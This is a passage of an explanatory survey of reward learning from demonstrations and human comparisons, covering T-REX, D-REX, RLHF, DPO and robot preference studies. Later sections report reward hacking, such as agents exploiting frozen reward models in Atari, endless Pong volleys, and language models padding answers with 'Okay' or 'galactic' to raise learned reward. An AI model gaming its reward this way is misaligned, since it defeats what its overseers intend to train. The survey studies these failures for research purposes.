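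More demonstrations did not always improve results. On a task in which a robot arm had to reach a target, three demonstrations led to worse results than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, since good ones are harder to give on that task. Bad demonstrations concentrate the probability around the wrong weights, and the person's answers then have to correct the error. To address this, a variant of DemPref includes the demonstration in each question as a third option. If the person prefers one of the new trajectories, it replaces the demonstration in the next question. This helped most when the original demonstration was poor.

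Fifteen people also trained a real robot arm, once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 questions, and once with IRL, using five demonstrations. Significantly more of them thought the robot did the job better with DemPref, and they preferred DemPref overall. Many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard. With IRL, the robot often didn't move toward the target, because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle. However, the participants did not find DemPref easier to use, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

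Bıyık and colleagues, whose paper extends this work, prove that collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields the most information. The intuition is that a program can adapt its questions to what the demonstrations revealed, while a person gives much the same demonstration regardless of what the program has learned. They also changed how the program picks questions. Two almost identical trajectories, such as a car merging at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, divide the likely weights evenly, but nobody can choose between them. Their rule therefore also favours questions that a person can answer with confidence.

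Demonstrations may mislead even when the demonstrator is skilled. Both papers cite a finding that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. DemPref can correct this error in its second stage if the questions happen to cover it. Automatic comparisons like those in the Atari study would reinforce it, because they always favour the person's behaviour over the agent's.

### Ranking demonstrations to go beyond them

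Poor demonstrations can still reveal the goal if someone ranks them. Suppose a robot has run at speeds of 1, 2 and 3. Ordinary IRL looks for a reward that makes these speeds optimal. A method that is also given the ranking, with 3 best and 1 worst, can learn a reward that increases with speed. Reinforcement learning can then use that reward to train the robot to run at 10, if it is able to.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a method called T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. T-REX trains the reward model with the same Bradley–Terry loss as before, but all the comparisons come from demonstrations ranked before training. For each Atari game, they ranked 12 recordings of full playthroughs, which gives 66 pairs. For most games, they then cut 6,000 pairs of shorter clips from these recordings and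 labeled the clip from the better playthrough as the better one. Many of these labels are wrong because a worse playthrough can contain good moments. To reduce these errors, they never started the clip from the better playthrough earlier than the clip from the worse one.

After that, the reward stays fixed, and a new policy trains on it from scratch. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration, and in Enduro 587, compared with 84. The Pong result was less impressive because the agent still lost by two points on average, having learned to prolong games rather than win them. In Hero it scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

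Partly trained programs produced these demonstrations, which were ranked by true score. Brown and colleagues also report the best of three runs rather than the average, which makes the results look better. Results with human data were more mixed. Using recordings of novice players, still ranked by score, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games. When online workers ranked the programs' recordings instead, their majority judgments matched the true scores on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

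Brown and colleagues report that T-REX scored higher than Ibarz and colleagues' method in Breakout, Qbert and Seaquest, even though its demonstrations were on average 38 times worse. They attribute the older method's lower scores to its margin loss. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets the best of three runs against an average. They also say the older method used 3,400 comparisons, but its scores come from the schedule of 6,800, so the paper understates how much less feedback T-REX used with its 66 rankings.

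The margin loss can't be the whole explanation, since removing it made the agent worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. T-REX scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge with novice demonstrations, the best of which had earned 2,600 points. Its policy starts out random, so a better reward helps little if the agent never reaches the places where it could collect it. Ranking seems most useful when exploration is easy and the demonstrator is mediocre. Starting with imitation is better suited to tasks where the agent needs a capable demonstrator's help to explore.

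### Rankings without a person

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the human ranking as well. Its method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations. It then runs that policy but, with probability $\epsilon$, replaces each action with a random one. More randomness should mean worse play, so D-REX ranks the resulting trajectories by $\epsilon$ and passes them to T-REX. The Atari experiments used $\epsilon$ values of 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

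D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, all except Pong. In the simulated Half-Cheetah task, it scored 973, compared with 188 for the demonstration. Its average improvement over the best Atari demonstration was 39%, excluding Qbert, where the agent found a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. As before, the demonstrators were partly trained programs, and the scores came from the best of three runs.

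The same paper gives a condition under which an agent is certain to outperform its demonstrator. Write $J^*$ for the expected total reward of the best policy and $J_D$ for the average total of the demonstrations, both under the true reward. If the learned reward is a weighted sum of features whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1, it is enough that

$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

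Here $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the agent's behaviour is from the best policy's, in terms of the features. The left side is the demonstrator's room for improvement, so a worse demonstrator is easier to beat. The right side grows quickly when the agent has to plan far ahead. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of only 0.01 per state adds 2 to the margin required. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and checking it requires knowing the true reward.

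Rankings make the learned reward more accurate. For a reward of this form, each comparison rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. If the planes were random, each comparison would remove half of the remaining weights on average, and seven would remove about 99%. Real comparisons overlap much more, so 99% is a best case. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) similarly treats human comparisons as extra linear constraints on the set of rewards that the demonstrations don't rule out.

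D-REX's weak point is its assumption that random actions make play steadily worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that this may not hold on more complex tasks. It also criticises both methods for fixing the reward before reinforcement learning starts, because the agent may reach situations that no demonstration covered. Ibarz and colleagues' agents had similar problems when they trained on frozen reward models. Researchers still build on both methods. *TROFI* (2025) uses the T-REX loss to add rewards to stored data, and *SPLASH! Sample-efficient Preference-based inverse reinforcement learning for Long-horizon Adversarial tasks* (2025) adapts D-REX to long team games such as capture the flag.

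### One stage or two?

Most of these methods either stop using demonstrations once they start on comparisons or use only one kind of feedback. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), a different group, describe demonstrations followed by comparisons as the standard approach. They object that the agent may forget, or never use, information that only the demonstrations contain. Their method, LEOPARD, trains the reward model on demonstrations and comparisons throughout.

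It treats each demonstration as better than everything the agent does. If a demonstration has a predicted total of 2 and two clips of the agent have totals of 1 and 0, the predicted probability of picking the demonstration is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1 + e^0} \approx 0.67,$$

and training raises it. The same formula can handle demonstrations of what not to do, which count as worse than the agent's behaviour.

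On four simulated tasks, with 16 runs of each, LEOPARD clearly outperformed a two-stage method that first fitted a reward to the demonstrations by IRL and then refined it with comparisons. The two-stage method differs slightly from that of Ibarz and colleagues, who keep the demonstrations in the agent's memory throughout. The best mix of feedback varied by task. Demonstrations alone gave the best results on two tasks, demonstrations with comparisons did so on a third, and the fourth needed every type of feedback, including bad examples.

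The demonstrations in these tests were good because they came from a program trained on the true reward. With a weak demonstrator, LEOPARD could have the same problem as the automatic comparisons in Breakout. The reward model would keep training as if every demonstration were better than everything the agent does, even after the agent began to play better than the demonstrator. Combining demonstrations with comparisons can also make training unstable. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that imitation and preference losses interfered with each other in an earlier one-stage method, and avoids the conflict by using a single loss.

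The largest recent project, *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), combines both signals on a far larger scale than the Atari work. It trains a general reward model for robots on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot. The model learns from expert recordings to estimate progress, from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at the end. A failed attempt has no obvious progress score, since the robot may pick up a cup and then drop it, so *Robometer* pairs it with a successful one and trains the model to prefer the success. This method is close to the automatic comparisons of 2018 and needs no extra human labels.

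The program also creates examples of failure by playing part of an expert's video backwards. Adding comparisons made the model better at telling successful attempts from poor ones, even when all its training recordings came from experts. In tests on real robots, policies that used Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those that used the best alternative.

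## Where is the imitation start used today?

The best-known use of the imitation start is in language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can therefore serve as a policy whose observation is the request and the text so far, and whose action is the next token. Pretraining on a huge collection of text teaches the model to predict the next token, but this doesn't necessarily make it helpful. A model that has only learned to continue web pages may answer a question with more questions.

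Researchers at OpenAI extended the method from games and simulated robots to language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started with the pretrained model GPT-2 and used 5,000 human choices to make its continuations of stories more cheerful or more descriptive. Raters preferred the results to the original model's in over 85% of cases. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) first trained the policy to imitate demonstrations, which were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent. They called the resulting models InstructGPT, and the method became known as reinforcement learning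 from human feedback (RLHF).

### The recipe and its drift penalty

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT as follows:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. This stage used 33,000 prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning with PPO trained the imitating policy to write answers that the reward model scored highly. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no further human labels.

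Ranking saves the contractor reading time, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons and the contractor reads the prompt only once. The reward model trains on the same Bradley–Terry loss as in 2017, but each answer gets a single score instead of a sum over steps. The model starts as a copy of a language model trained by imitation, with a new final layer that outputs a number, so it doesn't have to learn English from the comparisons.

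The third stage maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(z)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the answer that the current policy $\pi$ writes, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The policy $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the imitating policy from the first stage. The second term in the brackets is the drift penalty, which grows when $\pi$ writes answers that $\pi_0$ would have been unlikely to write. With $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the penalty for an answer that is 100 times more likely under $\pi$ than under $\pi_0$ reduces the reward by $0.2 \times \log 100$, or about 0.9 points.

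The last term, with weight $\eta$, rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text $z$. Ouyang and colleagues added it because tuning had lowered the model's scores on some standard language tests. The term made little difference to what raters preferred.

Without this last term, the best possible policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

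The learned reward therefore reweights the answers that the imitating policy might have given. If $\beta = 0.5$, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to imitation, while a very small $\beta$ concentrates it on the answers with the highest learned reward.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the policy from settling on one kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they let the policy drift further, it earned more reward but wrote less natural text.

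Each part of the recipe has a counterpart in the Atari experiments of 2018:

| | Atari | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Recordings of an expert's play | Written answers |
| Imitation | Margin loss that favours the expert's actions | Prediction of the next token |
| Comparisons | Pairs of short clips | Two or more whole answers to one prompt |
| Learned reward | A score for each step | A score for each answer |
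| Hold on the starting behaviour | Margin loss throughout training | Drift penalty |
| Reinforcement learning | DQfD | PPO |

The fifth row pairs the two least similar items, the margin loss and the drift penalty. The margin loss pushes the agent to act as the expert did in the recorded situations. The drift penalty applies to whatever the model is now writing and pulls it towards the imitating policy, including that policy's faults. Both can hold back a learner that has become better than the expert or policy it is pulled towards, as the margin loss did in Enduro.

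### What changes when raters judge whole answers

Judging whole answers removes three of the four assumptions that the Atari reward model needed. The score doesn't have to be a sum over steps. The reward model reads the entire prompt and answer, so a short memory is no longer a problem. The rater doesn't have to ignore what happens after the clip, because the answer is complete. This is less true of a long conversation, where a poor answer can cause trouble later. The remaining assumption is that one number can express everything the rater cares about.

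Adding a constant to every reward, which could teach an agent in other settings to avoid its goal, is also harmless for a language model. The model receives one score per answer, however long the answer is, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change which answer is best. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

The drawback is a less informative signal. One false sentence may lower the score of an answer several hundred tokens long, and the policy has to learn from many other answers which tokens lowered the score.

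The starting point matters even more for language models than for Atari agents. GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 tokens at every step, so a random policy would write gibberish, and a rater could learn nothing useful by comparing two samples. Comparisons of random play are similarly unhelpful in Montezuma's Revenge, but more useful in Pong.

Imitation alone makes a usable assistant, but training on a learned reward improves it. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest imitation-only model 73.4% of the time (±2 points). Contractors who had supplied none of the training data showed similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of its own raters. However, InstructGPT took more human effort, because it was trained on rankings as well as demonstrations. Giving the imitation-only model more demonstrations might have closed part of the gap.

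Some of the gain in such tests may also come from features that raters like for the wrong reasons. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters preferred a feedback-trained model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for an imitation-only model ten times as large. But the feedback-trained models also wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of their advantage over imitation at the larger of the two sizes tested.

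After training with 60,000 labels, Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred these copies even to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some raters checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy.

### Automatic checks, AI raters and direct optimisation

By 2025, human comparisons were one source of reward among several. In mathematics, a program can often check whether the final answer is right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on such checks, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as keeping the RLHF objective but replacing the reward model. The advantage of a reliable check is that the policy can't earn reward by exploiting a learned model's mistakes, though it can still exploit a badly written check.

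*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a general reinforcement learning stage that combined three kinds of reward. Fixed rules scored things such as whether an answer had the required format. For some prompts the researchers had a reference answer, and another language model scored the policy's answer against it. For prompts with no reference answer, they used a reward model trained on human preference data, which could handle a broader range of requests and made Qwen3 more helpful and engaging. This is one developer's method from May 2025, so it can't show how common the combination is at the end of 2026. It does suggest that human comparisons remain useful for open-ended requests, where nobody can write a rule or a single right answer.

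Comparisons can also train a model to write the criteria that another model uses to judge. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), people choose between two long research reports on the same question. A language model then writes a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for that question, and is rewarded if the rubric ranks the two reports as the people did. Such rubrics are later used to score new reports during training. The rubric writer is also rewarded for correct formatting and by an AI judge, but only the ranking reward comes directly from people's choices.

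Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the comparisons and drops the separate reward model. It rests on the formula for the best policy above. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share this constant, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ becomes

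$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}.$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and training has doubled the probability of the first answer and halved that of the second. Then $\Delta$ is about 0.69, and the first answer has a predicted two-in-three chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the policy itself to make such predictions fit the recorded choices. This is close to contrastive preference learning, but each probability is measured relative to the one the imitating policy assigns. This comparison serves the same purpose as the drift penalty.

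A system can use both DPO and a learned judge. *C2* (2026) uses DPO to train a model to write rubrics, from pairs in which one rubric is better than the other. A second model then judges answers using the rubric, or without one if it classifies the rubric as misleading.

AI raters are cheaper than people, but they can reward the wrong thing. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), AI judges and human experts generally ranked the tested models in a similar order. But the experts consistently ranked one model low, largely because its answers were long-winded, while the AI judges scored it highest among the models trained by reinforcement learning. Without the human ranking, the researchers might have picked that model as their best. So developers who train entirely on AI judgments still have a reason to collect some human comparisons as a check.

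### Robots that imitate and then improve

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann et al., 2025) traces many of the basic techniques to control and robotics. Robotics researchers now often follow the same order used for language models, starting with imitation and then using human judgments. The last stage usually differs because a physical robot can't practise for millions of steps. Several recent methods train on recorded behaviour instead of using reinforcement learning by trial and error, and favour the parts that score highly under the learned reward.

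In Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), *How to Peel with a Knife*, a robot arm first learned to peel vegetables and fruit by imitating 50 to 200 strokes steered by a person. The researchers then froze this policy and trained a small network to correct its movements, giving more weight to recorded movements with a high reward. Success rose from 60% to 100% on apples and from 80% to 100% on potatoes, but with only five trials per condition, those rises could be due to chance. The increase in the average quality score for apples, from 3.8 to 7.1 out of a maximum of 9, is more persuasive.

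Training on the same weighted data without the imitating policy failed in every trial. This is evidence for imitating first, but it doesn't test the from-scratch start in Atari, because the robot never explored by itself. The reward also came from scores, not comparisons. One expert scored the thickness of the peel twice a second and gave each stroke an overall score. On held-out strokes, the reward model ordered more than 90% of pairs as the expert had, so a person with a fixed scoring scheme can apparently score consistently enough for this task.

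Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did use comparisons in a larger real-robot study, *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They suspected that a single overall judgment of a long task hides too much. In one attempt at serving toast, for example, a robot may pick it up with the gripper's bare fingers, which is unhygienic. In another, it may use the spatula but drop the toast. A rater asked which attempt is better overall has to weigh hygiene against success, and another rater, or the same rater on another day, might weigh them differently.

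Their raters instead compared two complete attempts on several criteria, such as speed, smoothness and hygiene. For the toast task, the raters chose the criteria themselves, producing 41 different labels. One reward model learned to score an attempt on any criterion named in words, using the Bradley–Terry loss for each. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained robot policy on the recorded attempts, with each attempt's scores written into its instructions. The policy learned what a fast or a clumsy attempt looks like, and at test time the researchers put high scores in the instructions. Between rounds, the robot made new attempts for the raters to compare.

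The table gives success rates on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per method on each task. The third column adds the robot's own successful attempts to the imitation data. The fourth uses ordinary overall comparisons, with about as many answers as the last column or, for the shorts, more of the raters' time.

| Task | Imitation | Imitation plus successes | Overall comparisons | Comparisons by criterion |
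|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 68% | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Serve toast | 15% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 10% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in the right bowl | 33% | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 31% | 37% | 34% | 75% |

The averages slightly overstate the new method's advantage. The cube task tested whether users could steer the robot towards one of three bowls, so imitation's 33% is what a random choice of bowl would give. Without that task, comparisons by criterion still average 73%, against 40% for the best alternative. The 34% for overall comparisons is more surprising, because it is barely above imitation. Both kinds of comparison used the same method for training the policy, so the difference probably comes from what the raters had to report. One number per attempt seems to be too little information for long household tasks, even when all the raters want the same thing.

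Keeping the criteria separate also helped the robot go beyond its demonstrations. In a simulated task, the demonstrations included fast placements of a nut on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. When asked for both speed and the right peg, the policy placed the nut there in about 253 time steps. A policy trained on overall comparisons took more than 390.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, give the reward model a head start instead of the policy. They collect 100 human comparisons on each of a few related tasks and none on the new one. When the agent starts the new task, the program matches pairs of its clips to similar pairs from the old tasks and copies the human answers, giving doubtful matches less weight. The policy learns by trial and error in simulation, without demonstrations. On a real arm, the trained policies stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an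 object into a container in 6 of 10, compared with 2 and 1 for an earlier transfer method. The method assumes that people want similar things on the old and new tasks, such as a direct approach and a steady grip, so it can't supply a preference that was absent from the old tasks.

Other robot researchers have replaced the human rater with a model. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) uses Gemini, a model that reads images and text, to compare clips against a written description of the task, then fits the policy to those answers with contrastive preference learning. The method performed competitively in simulation and outperformed the methods it was compared with on real robots. Wang and colleagues got poorer results from GPT-4o as a rater. Its answers matched the true reward less often than answers they had copied from people on other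 tasks, perhaps because it judged whether a movement looked plausible and missed what made it good. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may judge robot clips better.

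## Why must feedback continue during training?

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to that in its training comparisons, and reinforcement learning changes the agent's behaviour, so some safeguard is necessary. In the Atari experiments, raters kept comparing clips while the agent trained. InstructGPT's raters had finished before reinforcement learning began, so the drift penalty instead kept the policy close to answers like those they had judged.

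*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the statistical point that a reward model that predicts well on the behaviour people compared may still predict poorly on the different behaviour that the trained policy produces. Because training raises the predicted reward, it shifts the policy towards behaviour that the reward model overrates.

A small error in the reward model can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a language model's answers contains a trick that the reward model overrates by 5 points, and that all answers otherwise score the same. Only about one test comparison in 500 would include the trick, so the reward model would still look accurate. With a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy under the learned reward multiplies the odds of the trick by $e^{5/0.5}$, or about 22,000, so the trick would appear in about 96% of answers.

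New comparisons can correct a reward model that overrates a trick the policy has learned. Once the trick is common, raters see it and prefer answers without it, so the reward model learns to score it lower. If the reward model underrates a behaviour, the error is harder to correct because the policy avoids that behaviour and raters may never see it.

It also follows that a reward model needn't be accurate everywhere. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced QPA, argues that comparisons of behaviour the current policy rarely produces may improve the reward model overall but do little to help train the policy.

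### Asking every question at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout it. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that kept repeating the same sequence of events.

Their explanation is that the agent's behaviour changed after the questions had stopped, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the missing part was probably the value of scoring. An untrained player misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so early clips contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad and little about anything else. If the model only penalises misses, an endless volley earns the maximum reward. The synthetic rater in this test made no mistakes, so human error can't explain the failure.

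### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run on each of nine games, froze it, and trained a new agent on it. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing feedback, even though it never had to follow a half-trained reward model. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose while the game score fell sharply.

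The frozen models had trained on comparisons from every stage of the original run, so a lack of early clips doesn't seem to be the explanation. Ibarz and colleagues point to the timing of rewards. Their reward models matched the game's score better over 1,000 steps than over the 25 steps of a clip. A comparison constrains only a clip's total reward, so the model can assign reward slightly before or after the event that earned it.

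Suppose the reward model gives points for standing next to a key instead of picking it up. This does no harm as long as the agent always goes on to take the key, but a new agent might discover that it can earn more by standing there forever. If raters were still comparing clips, they would prefer those in which the agent took the key, and the reward model would learn to reward that instead.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. With continuing feedback, the score still fell at times while the predicted reward rose, especially when the comparisons contained mistakes, but these drops were temporary.

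### When a better agent leaves a worse reward

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied frozen rewards in more detail. They trained an agent together with a reward model, then froze the reward model and used it to train new, randomly initialized agents. A synthetic rater supplied all the comparisons, choosing between clips with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model.

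On the Half-Cheetah, the rater gave 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how long the original agent practised, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five new agents on each model. The original agent performed better when it practised longer, but the new agents performed worse.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that this is due to the clips used to train the reward model. With 8 million steps, the original agent practised for 160,000 steps between rounds, so most clips showed it running well. With 1 million steps, the clips covered a much wider range of performance. A random agent needs a reward that guides it from bad running to good, and a model trained mostly on good running may not provide one. They based this explanation on a comparison of example sets of clips, so it is a hypothesis. It also differs from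 the problem in Atari, where the new agents found loopholes.

Their other main experiment did produce false rewards that an agent can exploit. The agent moved around a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms with a narrow gap between them, and it earned reward for staying in the inside room. The original agents rarely left that room, so the reward model had little data about the other room and sometimes gave high scores to places in it. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with a true reward near zero.

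Averaging five reward models removed the failures in this grid by evening out the extreme scores in the outside room. The original agents performed about equally well with one model or five, so the difference would not have shown up in the usual test of a reward model, which is how well the agent trained alongside it performs. Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward model, so an ensemble might have helped their new agents too, though loopholes in Atari games could be harder to remove this way.

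The problem didn't arise in a 10-by-10 grid with one rewarding corner, where longer practice did not harm the new agents. The true rewards in all these tests were simple, and McKinney and colleagues don't claim that their remedies would work on harder tasks. They argue more broadly that a method has not really learned a reward function if the result can't train another agent. This matters to anyone who hopes to reuse the reward with a better algorithm, though not to someone who only wants the original agent.

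### Faults that raters don't see

Ibarz and colleagues concluded that keeping a person in the training loop is effective at preventing reward hacking in Atari games. The evidence supports this for faults that raters see often enough to correct. By the end of a run, they requested only about five comparisons, or ten clips, per 100,000 steps. At that rate, a rater would see a fault present in 1% of clips about once every million steps, and a fault present in one clip in 10,000 about once every 100 million steps, which is twice the length of the whole run.

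An agent usually exploits a high-reward loophole more often as it learns, so raters are likely to see it eventually, but only after the agent has used it many times. That delay is harmless in a video game, but it would be a serious weakness in a task where a single mistake does lasting damage.

The fault must also be visible in a short clip. Two seconds of the endless Pong volley look like competent play, and only someone who watches for longer will see the problem. Language models can have a similar problem when each answer is acceptable but the model gives almost the same one every time.

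In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to reply to counselling patients and another to write stories, each with a fixed reward model. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Predicted reward kept rising in both tasks, while scores on separate tests of quality rose and then fell.

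A rater comparing two counselling replies has little reason to object to "Okay". Baldo and colleagues therefore had a second language model examine 32 answers at a time, look for patterns the reward model seemed to favour, and write penalties for them. Another model checked every new answer against the current list of penalties. At the end of training, the counselling policy scored 3.80 on the separate test, while the policy trained without penalties scored 3.37. This is also continuing feedback, but it comes from AI models that examine many answers together instead of from people who judge one pair at a time.

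They also tried repairing the reward model once and freezing it again. They added about 15,000 pairs, chosen to discourage the faults they had found, to the original 30,000, then trained a new policy. It exploited the repaired model too, mostly in new ways. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons was 78.5% before the repair and 78.6% after, so neither failure could be detected from test accuracy.

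### Refreshing the reward model of a language model

Repairing the reward model several times works better than repairing it once, at least in simulation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes four rounds of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and training a policy. Each round used 1,000 prompts, and a much larger reward model replaced the human raters. The drift penalty was very weak, so the policy could move far from its starting point.

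After one round of comparisons, the true score collapsed below zero once the policy had drifted far enough. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the imitating policy kept positive scores at the same distance. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it had more data. But a model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse, so newer comparisons helped even without more data.

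The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some reward hacking remained after the fourth. When the researchers started a new round from the previous round's policy instead of the one trained by imitation, the policy often couldn't recover from earlier damage. Its answers had become less varied, which probably left few better answers for the new reward model to reinforce.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind updated the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their best method matched a policy whose reward model had been trained on 200,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers. The policy was a language model with 9 billion parameters, and a larger model simulated the rater.

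The tenfold saving comes from both fresh comparisons and the way the best method chose them. It picked the pairs on which 100 small reward networks disagreed most, a more elaborate version of the rule that had mixed results in 2017. Updating the reward model without this rule still beat keeping it fixed, but by less.

Even with continuing feedback, earlier methods that updated both models together improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every learning signal, which slightly raises the probability of both answers in a pair.

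Other researchers try to update the reward model without asking people more questions. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) does this in every round using the policy's internal states, and *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses groups of the policy's latest answers. These methods may help the reward model keep up with changes in the policy, but they seem less suited to detecting that people dislike a new behaviour, because they don't ask anyone about it.

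### When fixed data is enough

Fixed comparisons can be enough if they already cover the behaviour the policy needs. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) shows theoretically that a policy learned from a fixed dataset can compete with any policy that the dataset covers well. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a guarantee, which also depends on coverage, for a simpler method that maximises the learned reward without extra caution about uncertain answers. Neither result helps much if the best behaviour is absent from the data, as it is when an agent starts at random.

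A fixed reward can also work if the policy stays close to familiar situations. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that training on an imperfect reward can still improve the true reward if a suitable penalty limits changes in how often the policy visits each state. The usual drift penalty measures changes in actions instead, but a small change in steering can put a car on a different road. In the experiments, penalising changes in the states visited worked better in every environment.

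Fixed data is sometimes better than fresh data. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared training on answers from an existing dataset with training on the model's own new answers. The same program judged both sets. The table shows the change in each model's win rate on a standard test, in percentage points. The second round follows a first round of training on fixed answers.

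| Model | Round 1, fixed answers | Round 1, own answers | Round 2, fixed answers | Round 2, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | +3.1 | +9.5 | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Zephyr | +12.7 | +5.6 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 | +0.5 | −1.1 |

Zephyr at first gained more from comparisons of a fixed set of answers, then much more from comparisons of its own. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model needs varied examples early on and benefits from comparisons of its own answers once those are good enough. Because the experiment used DPO, which has no separate reward model, it can't show whether freezing one would have been safe. It does show that new comparisons help little while the policy's answers are still poor.

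## What does repeated inverse reinforcement learning prove, and does it describe this method?

Experiments show that continuing feedback helps, but they don't show how many corrections an agent needs before it stops making serious mistakes. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh, answers that question for an idealised agent that performs a series of tasks for one person, who corrects it whenever it does badly. The results help explain why corrections of an agent's own behaviour are so informative, but they rest on assumptions that learning from comparisons doesn't satisfy.

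### One person, many tasks

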